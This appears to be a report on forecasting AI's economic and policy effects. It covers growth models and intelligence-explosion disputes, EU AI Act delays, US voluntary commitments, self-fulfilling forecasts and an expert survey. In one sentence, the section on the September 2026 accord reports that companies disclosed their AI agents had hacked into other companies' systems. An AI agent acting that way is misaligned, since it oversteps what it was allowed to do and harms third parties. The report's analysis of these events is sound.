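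Spending on AI agents could provide better evidence. If agents get cheaper and firms respond by spending a larger share of their budgets on them for the same tasks, the elasticity for those tasks is probably above 1. Researchers would have to hold the set of tasks fixed, since total spending on agents could also rise as agents become able to do new tasks.

### Simulating the whole loop

Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. In a version based on American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent above their earlier trend. In another, machines improve everywhere as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10 percent a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

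In the slower version of the model, growth looks the same for about 75 years whether 3 percent of tasks always need people or none do, so even accurate growth figures for most of this century would not show which is true. If some tasks always need people, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which the model sets at 0.5 percent a year.

The long-run results are also very sensitive to the inputs. If the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, growth in the slower version eventually rises to 19 percent a year. Growth rises this high because the model's measure of feedback between automation and research is 0.95, close to the threshold of 1 above which growth explodes. The measure depends on the past rate of automation, which Jones and Tonetti estimated by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool how far firms had automated a list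 of tasks in different years. By their approximate formula, halving this rate would reduce the feedback to about 0.57 and long-run growth to little more than 1 percent a year. They describe their simulations as "inherently speculative".

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement between economists and AI optimists largely to economists' belief in weak links. But people who take weak links seriously can still expect rapid growth if they think automation will come sooner. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to a talk by Jones, Bayesian Investor expects earlier automation and therefore forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040.

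Epoch AI's model, *GATE* (2025), adds the development of AI. Investment pays for chips and for research on better chips and algorithms. The resulting computing power determines which tasks AI can do and how many digital workers can do them. Their work raises output, part of which pays for more AI. The model's default value for r is −0.65, which means an elasticity of about 0.6 and fairly strong bottlenecks between tasks. Even so, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027 in its default simulation.

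Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* calls that figure extremely unlikely and reports that growth usually still accelerates greatly even with much tighter bottlenecks. One reason is that the model assumes a planner who makes all the investment decisions and knows in advance how well AI will work. Epoch AI therefore added optional settings in which investors are uncertain about AI, or developers receive only part of the benefit of their research and so invest less.

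*GATE* leaves out AI's effect on research outside AI, which probably makes its growth forecasts too low. It also leaves out shortages of training data, so it may predict automation too early. According to its documentation, the evidence for many key inputs, including the elasticity, is very limited. The model also can't calculate wages or interest rates, which forecasters could have compared with market prices long before any growth explosion.

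### Physical and social limits

Some objections to explosive growth concern natural resources. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from the sun as people use, and that built-up areas cover only about 1.5 percent of habitable land. These limits leave room for output to grow roughly a hundredfold, which would take 18 years at 30 percent a year. This is a good answer to the claim that explosive growth is physically impossible, but it doesn't show that anyone could build power stations fast enough. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that China sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and briefly reached 15 percent, and that AI could help double that. But China is a weak precedent because it was catching up with technology that already existed elsewhere.

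Chips are a more immediate constraint. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the American labour force. Software as capable as a person would therefore have added little to the world's labour supply at first. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power devoted to frontier AI doubles every six months, a tenfold increase in 20 months. That growth will have to slow if the supply of chips or electricity can't keep up, and *GATE* doesn't fully account for either.

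Research could be held back by slow experiments, since a crop trial takes a season no matter how many AI researchers there are. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that buying more AI workers could produce explosive growth without any new ideas, so they think disappointing research is very unlikely to prevent it. But if research disappoints, the forecast depends on the cost of an AI worker, which is uncertain by a factor of ten in their own sources.

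Robots may take much longer to develop than AI for office work. Automation could then spread over so many decades that growth never becomes explosive. If full automation eventually raises output 10,000-fold, spreading the increase evenly over 80 years gives growth of about 12 percent a year, far above today's rate but well below the 30 percent that counts as explosive. Erdil and Besiroglu consider 30 to 40 years the longest plausible delay between AI's first noticeable effect on growth and full automation. Spreading the same increase evenly over 35 years gives about 30 percent a year, so their range includes both explosive and slower growth. They add that much of the gain would probably come at the end, when automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks.

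People may also have to supervise AI that they can't fully trust. If people must keep doing a quarter of tasks for this reason and the elasticity is one-third, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula limits the total gain to a factor of eight. They accept that this could prevent explosive growth, although they consider both numbers pessimistic.

Customers may prefer people for some work even if AI can do it. Jones and Tonetti list kindergarten teaching, professional sport and caring for a patient with dementia among the tasks that people seem likely to keep doing for decades. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that this objection may underestimate AI that can do whatever people do. Their reply is convincing for bookkeeping, where customers want correct accounts, but much less so for football, where they want to watch people play. As other goods became cheaper, people could spend a growing share of their income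 on human services, whose output can't grow quickly. The size of that share would depend on the preferences of people much richer than any who have been studied.

Most of these objections matter more if the elasticity is low, so they are likely to hold or fail together. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against combining the objections' probabilities as if they were independent.

### The dispute over an intelligence explosion

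Many forecasters expect AI to accelerate AI research before it transforms the rest of the economy. In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves its own algorithms without needing more chips, and each improvement helps it find the next. The wider economy could still be short of robots, power stations and people for the remaining work. By the calculations above, even unlimited cognitive work might raise output by less than half, unless it also led to better robots and other machines.

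In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a November interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ege Erdil gave a 10 to 20 percent chance of such an explosion within three years. Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance of an explosion above 50 percent and thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027. They agreed that the situation calls for a serious plan either way.

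Erdil does not think there is enough evidence that AI can keep improving itself for long with a fixed supply of chips and data. If an improvement doubles the efficiency of AI software, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Progress then accelerates only if doubling the number of researchers eventually more than doubles efficiency again, which in the research equation means that λ/φ must be greater than 1. The estimate for the American economy is less than a third of that, though software may be easier to improve. METR found faster progress at Anthropic, but this doesn't settle the question because the company's computing power was also growing.

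Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a discussion between the researchers James Tillman and Tom Davidson, considers whether a lack of large experiments could hold back AI research. Some breakthroughs, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, bring benefits only at large scale. Even a large number of AI systems doing research might miss them if they could run only small experiments. Davidson doubts that a shortage of data would stop an intelligence explosion, but AI companies hold most of the evidence that would settle such questions. They could provide some of it by publishing how well algorithms that worked in small experiments did in large ones.

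Another disagreement is whether computers can check progress in AI research automatically, as they can check a mathematical proof. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicts that AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. He bases this partly on how fast AI has advanced in fields where computers can check the results. One critic replied that most of the work lies in deciding what to measure and in creating the data. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) proposes measures such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen, or whether an AI trained only on texts from before 1700 can work out general relativity. Rapid gains on tests like these, without special training for them, would be good evidence for his view, but gains on coding tests alone would not, because AI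 companies already train heavily for those.

For 2027, Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the large online games store Steam and robots that can fold laundry at roughly human speed. Success at these tasks would also be consistent with Kokotajlo's forecast of superintelligence that year, but failure would count against both forecasters.

Waiting until 2029 will not settle the dispute unless an explosion happens. If Erdil puts the chance of one by then at 20 percent and Kokotajlo puts it at 50 percent, the absence of an explosion would be only 1.6 times as likely on Erdil's view as on Kokotajlo's. A stronger test would be whether progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research at a company whose computing power stays the same. If AI did nearly all of the research and progress still didn't speed up, that would be strong evidence against Kokotajlo's view. Several doublings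 in efficiency, each faster than the last, would be strong evidence against Erdil's.

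## Predicting how governments will respond

Most growth models leave governments out, and in its dates for automated research, the AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows the companies down. A forecast of what governments will do has to cover several steps. A problem has to get the attention of voters or officials, someone has to propose a rule, a legislature or minister has to adopt it, the rule has to take effect, and an authority has to enforce it. "Governments will regulate AI" is too vague to be a useful forecast, because a law requiring a human signature on every set of accounts could pass this year and not affect any bookkeepers for another three.

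None of these stages has produced a long series of comparable data. Pollsters can track attention, but a single incident can change it within days. Bills are easy to count, but most never become law. The EU has passed one general law on AI and the US Congress has passed none, so there are almost no start dates to compare. Enforcement has the shortest record, since EU authorities gained the power to enforce most of that law only in August 2026. By contrast, AI companies release enough models every year for forecasters to fit a trend line.

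Government responses are also hard to predict because the people who make the decisions change. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Predicting the reversal from earlier AI policy would also have required predicting the result of the 2024 election.

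### The EU AI Act's timetable

Anyone forecasting the contents of the EU's AI Act in 2021 would probably have missed its rules for the large models behind systems such as ChatGPT. The Act sets stricter duties for riskier uses of AI. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, national leaders asked in October 2020 for a clear definition of high-risk AI, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later, and legislators then added the rules for large models. Negotiators for the national governments and the European Parliament agreed on a text in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

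Even the final formalities took longer than expected. In March, the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024) put the Act's official publication in May and the first bans in December. In June, the law firm Osborne Clarke (2024) reported that publication had slipped to mid-July, although the text was settled. The later deadlines depended on the publication date, so the first bans began in February 2025.

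The duties for high-risk systems were postponed for much longer. These duties cover stand-alone systems, such as those used to decide who gets a loan, and AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

| High-risk AI | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendment | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

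Providers of stand-alone systems originally had two years from the Act's entry into force to prepare, but they will have three years and four months if the new date holds.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives two main reasons for the delay it introduced: the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national bodies that would oversee them. By June 2025, a briefing from the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) had linked to April news reports that the standards bodies were behind schedule. Anyone following their work could have predicted a delay months before the Commission proposed one in November. Politics may also have played a part, since Euronews (2025) quoted a critic who called the proposal a "deregulate to accelerate" strategy.

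For months afterwards, companies didn't know which date to prepare for. According to *A view from Brussels*, from the privacy association IAPP, the Commission wanted the duties to begin 6 or 12 months after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready. The Council and Parliament chose fixed dates instead, but didn't agree on them until May 2026. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties were originally due to begin.

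The published timetable for the EU AI Act was an unreliable forecast, even though those who set it had the legal power to carry it out. An earlier version of the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gave August 2027 for the full roll-out, and the current version gives August 2028. Other dates held, including those for the first bans and for the rules on general-purpose models. The high-risk duties depended more heavily on standards that other organisations had yet to write, so progress on those standards was a better guide to timing than the date in the law.

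The history of a similar law would also have helped. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, took six years and four months to go from proposal to application. The same interval from the AI Act's proposal in April 2021 would have put the start of its high-risk duties in August 2027, a year after the date the Act first set and less than four months before the date now set. This is only one comparison, chosen with hindsight, but a forecaster could have made it on the day the AI Act was proposed.

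The amendment loosened the Act's duty to train staff about AI, but it also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Negotiators agreed on that ban in May 2026, and it took effect less than seven months later. The high-risk duties will have taken more than six and a half years from proposal to application. A single forecast of how strict EU policy would become, or how fast, could not have captured both the ban and the high-risk duties.

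Enforcement may take longer still. National authorities gained their powers in August 2026, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that an authority can use these powers in practice only once its government has set it up. Governments were supposed to designate the authorities by August 2025.

### The American turn to voluntary commitments

American policy on AI safety changed faster than European policy, and without a new law. In February 2026, the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) described how American officials rejected global governance of AI and promoted its adoption. The administration also proposed a framework that would override state AI laws and create no new regulators, according to a summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

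By May, however, officials wanted to test models before their release. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies agreed to give the Commerce Department early versions to evaluate. An executive order on 2 June led to a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced models. The government kept the framework confidential, and in September Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still asking the president to publish it. Outside forecasters therefore couldn't be sure what the existing policy was or what would come next.

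On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that it calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. The accord came after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. To predict the accord in January, a forecaster would have needed to predict both those incidents and the administration's reaction.

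Public opinion would not have been enough to predict the accord either. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17 to 20 September in which 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent said it would be good to slow AI development. Five weeks before the midterm elections, the president nonetheless backed voluntary standards and renewed his support for building data centres quickly.

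Even the people involved disagreed about what would come next. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", according to Basu, while the president's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The text mentions possible future "laws or regulations", but the accord could be either the first stage of binding regulation or a substitute for it.

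### Testing forecasts of AI policy

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people who forecast AI well did so by taking straight lines on logarithmic charts seriously, and that politics has no such lines. Nardo's main evidence is Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario "What 2026 Looks Like", which was much more accurate about technology than about politics and culture. In Kokotajlo's later scenario, AI 2027, China centralises its AI companies by mid-2026, which did not happen. Nardo expects politics to matter more from now on, and past success in predicting AI capabilities to be less useful as a result.

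Two scenarios involving the same person are weak evidence about forecasting in general. Nardo also argues that AI 2027 made less precise predictions than the 2021 scenario, despite a bigger team and a shorter range, because politics had become more important. But the bigger team may instead have been more careful about stating its uncertainty.

Forecasting platforms offer a broader test, because their users answered dated questions about the AI Act. Metaculus' *Will the EU Parliament endorse a negotiating mandate for the AI Act* (2023) opened 11 days before the vote, and forecasters gave a 62 percent chance that Parliament would act in time, which it did. *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) concerned the rules for large models that legislators were then debating. Forecasters' final estimate was 99 percent, and the Act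 did include such rules. On Good Judgment Open's *Will the adopted EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act be published* (2023), users' final estimate was a 16 percent chance that the Act would appear in the EU's official journal before 25 May 2024, and it did not.

*When will the EU pass the AI Act?* (PhilippSchoenegger, 2021) produced the most impressive result, a final forecast only nine days off. The question opened in December 2021, and forecasters could update their predictions until the Act passed. By then negotiators had long settled the text, so the final forecast is not evidence that anyone knew the date in 2021.

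American questions are harder to learn from. In *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether Congress would pass a law substantively regulating AI before 2026. Its *Forecasted Questions* shows a consensus of 1 percent in December 2025, unchanged since June. Congress passed no general AI law that year. The forecasters were right, but so was anyone who assumed that Congress would go on as before. A method that always predicts no change will score well until policy changes, but it will miss that change, which is the most important thing to predict.

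Longer-range forecasts changed considerably. In August 2025, Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025) gave a 35 percent chance that the United States would require safety checks for AI models before January 2029. By October the chance had fallen to 25 percent, according to a list beside RyanBeck and colleagues' question. The same list gave a 72 percent chance that, before 2028, a new American law would regulate powerful open-source AI more tightly than closed-source AI.

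Those two forecasts are consistent only if there is at least a 47 percent chance that such a law passes but neither it nor any regulation or executive order requires safety checks. That is an oddly specific outcome to consider so likely, though it is possible, since Congress could restrict open-source models in some other way. Different people probably answered the two questions without comparing them.

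Neither question allowed for the September 2026 accord, which commits the companies to outside audits but doesn't count as mandatory safety checks because it requires nothing by law. Someone who gave mandatory checks a 25 percent chance can't tell from the accord whether that was too low. The blog Astral Codex Ten ran a forecasting contest with a question about an AI safety "statute or executive order" in 2026. The June order might count, depending on the detailed rules, although the review that followed it is voluntary. Questions that listed the possible responses, from no action through voluntary audits to a licensing law, would have been more informative than questions about binding rules alone.

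Policy forecasts also need to state how much AI progress they assume. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey in which experts, superforecasters and the public estimated how likely a major government is to restrict the release of an AI model. Many of the survey's questions specified a scenario of AI progress. This helps show whether people who think restrictions are unlikely expect weak AI or a weak government response.

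The platform results support Nardo's view that extending trends doesn't work for politics, but they also show that human judgement can work over short periods. Once the AI Act was moving through a known procedure, forecasters could follow its calendar and estimate how likely the next step was. The results offer no comparable evidence that anyone can predict AI policy several years ahead or which incident will put it on the agenda.

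### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

A forecast of AI's effects can prompt a government to prevent them. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible for this reason (recounted in Perdomo, 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*).

The economist Robert Lucas raised a related problem in 1976. Economists use past data to estimate how people behave, but people behave differently when policy changes, whether or not anyone publishes a forecast. Suppose data from recent years show how many bookkeepers firms dismiss when software becomes cheaper. If the government then taxes automation, firms will respond to cheaper software differently, and the old estimate will no longer apply.

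Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, answered Morgenstern's objection. A forecaster can allow for the public's reaction and look for a forecast that will still be right after people have reacted to it. Suppose that AI would displace 10 percent of workers if nobody expected it, and that each percentage point in a published forecast f prompts enough retraining and regulation to prevent half a point:

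displacement = 10 − 0.5f

If governments respond to a displacement forecast of f percent with policies that bring actual displacement to 10 − 0.5f percent, a forecast of 10 percent leads to displacement of 5 percent and is self-defeating. A forecast of 5 percent leads to displacement of 7.5 percent. A forecast comes true only if f = 10 − 0.5f, so f = 10/1.5, or about 6.7 percent.

The difficulty is that the forecaster has to know the 0.5, which is the size of the government's response and the very thing that nobody can estimate well:

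| Points prevented per point forecast | Forecast that would come true | Actual displacement after a forecast of 6.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 8.3% | 8.7% |
| 0.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 1 | 5% | 3.3% |

Palacio-Vera points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (2023) that the forecaster also has to know how many people will believe the forecast. The same announcement could have a large effect if it came from a central bank and almost none if it came from a blog.

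Grunberg and Modigliani's proof that a correct forecast exists assumes that the outcome changes smoothly as the forecast changes. Governments often don't react that way, because a law either passes or it doesn't. A forecast of 8 percent or more might trigger an emergency law that holds displacement to 4 percent, while any lower forecast triggers nothing and leaves it at 10 percent. In that case, no forecast can come true. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that a correct public forecast may not exist even in some otherwise well-behaved economies. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, maintained that at least one exists in most cases of self-defeating predictions.

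Forecasters could also find the right number by trial and error. In the first example, if they always publish the last result as the next forecast, they get 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 and 6.9, which approaches 6.7. Perdomo proves more generally that a suitable algorithm can learn accurate forecasts from repeated trials, even if people's reactions are not smooth. The algorithm chooses at random among several forecasts, so that they are right on average. But this method needs many similar cases, such as the thousands of patients for whom a hospital predicts heart disease, and a government will face the arrival of general AI only once.

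Perdomo also shows that an accurate forecast can be useless. If announcing a 50 percent chance of mass layoffs leaves officials undecided, layoffs might happen half the time. The forecast would be perfectly calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as predicted. But announcing a 10 percent chance might have reassured employers enough that layoffs happened only 10 percent of the time. That forecast would be equally well calibrated and have smaller errors, and fewer people would lose their jobs.

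### Investment that depends on forecasts

A forecast can come true because people believe it. Palacio-Vera distinguishes people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam, from people who do the same, like depositors in a bank run. Forecasts can be self-fulfilling when nearly everyone does the same as others, but expectations tend to be self-defeating when most people do the opposite.

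AI investment resembles a bank run in that expectations can help to fulfil themselves. Investors pay for data centres because they expect AI to become much more capable, and the data centres help to make it so. AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on data centres, which Bengio and colleagues describe as a bet that computing power will remain important.

When feedback is self-fulfilling, the correct forecast is very sensitive to the feedback's strength. Suppose investment would grow by 4 percent a year if nobody forecast any growth, and each point of forecast growth adds half a point. The forecast that comes true is then 4/(1 − 0.5), or 8 percent. If each point adds 0.8 points, it is 20 percent, and if each adds 0.9, it is 40 percent. In the displacement example, where the reaction is self-defeating, the same change from 0.8 to 0.9 would lower the correct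 forecast only from 5.6 to 5.3 percent. Misjudging the strength of a reaction therefore matters more when the reaction is self-fulfilling than when it is self-defeating.

Optimism can raise spending on AI, but it can't by itself make AI work. A bank can fail simply because its depositors expect it to, whereas an AI company that has built its data centres succeeds only if the extra computing power produces better models and customers pay for them. High investment is weak evidence that the forecasts behind it are right, because those forecasts helped to cause it. The new models' usefulness to customers is better evidence.

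Forecasts can also affect whether they come true by influencing policy. A confident forecast of growth may persuade a government to approve more power stations, which makes the growth more likely. People who warn of a disaster usually hope that someone will prevent it, but if someone does, the warning will look mistaken. They can avoid this by adding a condition, such as "if no government requires audits", but if a government then requires audits, nobody can check whether the forecast was right.

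### Who gains from a forecast

Many people who publish forecasts about AI have a stake in what others believe. According to Basu, a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's share sale set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Basu also reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Forecasts of rapid progress help such companies raise money. The warnings are harder to interpret. They may be sincere, but a company selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose risks, and warning that a technology is dangerous can make it sound powerful and valuable.

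Companies also have an interest in which policies governments choose. A company's prediction that voluntary standards will be enough is also an argument against stricter rules. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. This doesn't show that the donation bought the September accord or that any forecast was dishonest.

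Forecasters outside the companies can have political aims too. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project delayed their August 2026 forecasts partly because they were finishing a policy plan and proposals for regulating American AI companies. Short timelines make such proposals seem more urgent. But people who already expected AI to arrive soon have good reason to work on policy, so their forecasts may have led to their politics rather than the reverse.

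Ignoring everyone with a stake in AI would mean ignoring most of the people with the best information. Lifland and colleagues use surveys of Anthropic employees, who probably overestimate how much AI speeds up their coding, but argue that the trend is still informative unless the exaggeration has grown. The average estimate rose from a 1.25-fold speed-up to a fourfold one in seven months, and a constant bias would not easily explain so large a change.

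That is a reasonable defence of the trend, but a constant bias can still shift the predicted date. In Kokotajlo's calculation, the amount by which the speed-up exceeds 1 doubles every five months. If staff report twice the true amount and the forecaster doesn't correct for it, the predicted date will be five months too early. A bias that grew as employees became more enthusiastic would also make the trend look too steep. More surveys of the same employees could not reveal that bias, but timing similar work with and without AI could, if the company let outsiders choose the tasks and publish the results.

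## Asking experts for probabilities

Forecasters can also skip the chain of models and ask informed people for the result. Respondents then weigh AI progress, adoption, economics and politics however they think best, and can include considerations that no equation covers. But an answer such as "2.5 percent growth" combines several predictions, and a reader can't tell which of them produced it. To separate these predictions, Karger and colleagues' survey asked the same people how fast AI would improve, how the American economy would do at each speed, and which policies the government should adopt.

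The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy research), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, who answered between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour. Respondents therefore gave the questions much more thought than people give most surveys, but only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited, or 3 percent, finished. In a summary of the study, Karger and colleagues call the economists "leading", but only two of the 69 came from the group of well-known economists that included Nobel laureates, and 42 percent had fewer than 1,000 citations. Most of the economists worked in Europe, although the questions were about the United States.

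### Three speeds of AI progress

Karger and colleagues described three scenarios for the level AI might reach by the end of 2030. AI counted as having an ability only if it could match a human professional on cost and reliability. The scenarios covered research, creative work and office work as well as the two areas shown here. The last four columns give each group's average probability.

| Scenario | Software | Household robots | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
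|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Does half of freelance jobs that take a person 8 hours | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly | 39% | 38% | 45% | 41% |
| Moderate | Does almost all freelance jobs of up to 5 days | Load one in any American home, as fast as most people | 47% | 46% | 42% | 41% |
| Rapid | Outperforms every freelance engineer | Do the dishes in any home in the world and fix the plumbing | 14% | 16% | 13% | 18% |

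In the rapid scenario, no human bookkeeper can outperform AI either. The AI experts gave this scenario almost the same probability as the economists did, which is surprising if people who work on AI generally expect much faster progress.

The slow scenario may have been too easy to reach, at least for software. METR estimated a 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 as the survey was closing. Freelance jobs are messier than METR's tasks, so this doesn't prove that AI had met the scenario's standard for software, but AI was probably close with almost five years to go. Robots were much further behind. Respondents had to choose one scenario for everything, so two people who chose the same one may have imagined quite different futures.

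### Modest growth and fewer people working

All four groups expected growth close to its recent rate of 2.4 percent a year, and somewhat faster growth if AI progress is rapid. The table shows each group's median forecast. Growth is the annual average over the five years before the start of 2030 or 2050. Participation is the share of adults who work or are looking for work, which was 62.6 percent at the start of 2025.

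| Group | Growth to 2030 | If rapid | Growth to 2050 | If rapid | Participation in 2050 | If rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

A median of 2.5 percent does not rule out a belief in explosive growth, because someone who gives a 14 percent chance of 30 percent growth, and otherwise expects 2.5 percent, would still have a median close to 2.5. Respondents also gave the growth rate they thought had only a 10 percent chance of being exceeded. For the period to 2030, the median economist's answer was 4 percent, or 5.5 percent if AI progress is rapid. Most of these economists therefore expected modest growth even from AI that outperforms people at most cognitive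 and physical work.

The economists' growth forecasts also depended little on how likely they thought rapid progress was. They expected growth of 2.0 percent in the slow scenario, 2.6 percent in the moderate one and 3.3 percent in the rapid one. Weighting these by the average probabilities gives about 2.5 percent, which matches their overall forecast. If the chance of rapid progress were 50 percent instead of 14, the weighted figure would rise only to about 2.8 percent.

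Besides slow adoption, the economists cited an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips as reasons for caution. Karger and colleagues suggest that the charts of past growth shown next to the survey questions may also have made the economists more cautious. People asked for a number tend to stay close to one they have just seen. Hiding the charts from a random half of the respondents would have shown how much the charts affected the answers.

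The forecasts for work depart further from recent experience. With rapid AI progress, economists expected labour force participation to be 55 percent in 2050, 7 percentage points below its level in February 2026. With slow progress, they expected a fall of 2.8 points, mostly because the population is ageing. Karger and colleagues attribute the difference of 4.2 points to AI. Among 270 million adults, that is about 11 million people, which they round down to 10 million lost jobs. "Lost jobs" is a loose description, because participation also falls when people can afford to retire early.

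Economists who expected faster growth also expected far fewer people to work. Assuming rapid AI progress, about a quarter of the economists thought growth would reach at least 5 percent a year by 2030, and their median forecast for labor force participation in 2050 was 46.6 percent, compared with 58 percent among the others. Averaging the two groups' forecasts would produce a scenario that few economists in either group expect.

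Economists expected people to use generative AI in 10.1 percent of work hours in 2030, or 24.2 percent if AI progressed rapidly. The measured share was 6.3 percent in mid-2026, and it will reach about 11 percent at the start of 2030 if it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year. Adoption would therefore have to slow slightly to match the economists' overall forecast, and accelerate a great deal to match the rapid scenario.

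### Which policies they support

Respondents also judged six policies, and their support had little to do with the effects they predicted. Economists thought that a federal job guarantee would raise participation more than any other policy, by 2 percentage points in 2030 if AI progress is rapid. Karger and colleagues report that only 13.7 percent supported it and 56.8 percent opposed it. Economists expected retraining for displaced workers to raise participation by half as much, but 71.8 percent supported it. Better unemployment insurance had 62.3 percent support, although the median economist expected it to have no effect on growth or participation.

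Economists and the public had fairly similar forecasts for the economy but disagreed strongly about policy. Among the public, 57.1 percent supported the job guarantee, about four times the share among economists. Agreeing on a forecast would therefore not settle which policy to adopt, and anyone predicting the government's response would need to know whose preferences will count.

The survey asked about specific policy packages. Its universal basic income paid every adult $1,000 a month and came with a 15 percent tax on goods and services. Economists split almost evenly on it, with 37.4 percent in favour and 38.2 percent against, and many of the objections concerned the tax. A basic income funded another way might have had more or less support. Karger and colleagues also asked about support without specifying a scenario, so the results don't show what economists would want if AI progress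 were rapid. Some respondents thought rapid progress would make a basic income inevitable.

### Dividing up the variance

Two people can disagree about growth because they expect AI to develop differently or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. To separate these causes, Karger and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each person's answers, then divided the variance of the pooled forecasts, a measure of their spread, into four parts. They combined the slow and moderate scenarios here because they had asked for full ranges only for the rapid scenario and overall.

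| Source of variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

Most of the variation comes from each economist's own stated uncertainty. Disagreement between economists accounts for 16.4 percent, and nearly all of it is about how a given level of AI capability would affect growth. The economists disagree more about participation in 2050, where differences about AI's effects account for 39.7 percent of the variance and differences about AI progress for only 0.2 percent.

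The last two rows of the table come from simple formulas. Let p be the probability that a person gives to rapid progress, and d the difference in average expected growth between the rapid scenario and the combined one. Then:

uncertainty about the scenario = average of p(1 − p) × d²

disagreement about the scenario = variance of p × d²

Both depend on d, which is a belief about economics. If people think that better AI hardly changes growth, d is small, and even strong disagreement about AI progress adds little to the variance. The published shares imply that d was about 1 percentage point. With the same spread of probabilities, d would have to be about 7 points for disagreement about progress to add as much variance as disagreement about effects did in this survey.

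In one example from the study, the result reverses. One imaginary forecaster gives rapid progress a 40 percent chance and expects growth of 8 percent if it happens and 2 percent if it doesn't. Another gives it a 10 percent chance and expects growth of 6 percent with rapid progress and 2.4 percent without it. Disagreement about progress accounts for 11 percent of the variance, and disagreement about effects for only 3 percent. The method can therefore detect disputes about AI progress, but only among people who think progress matters a lot for growth.

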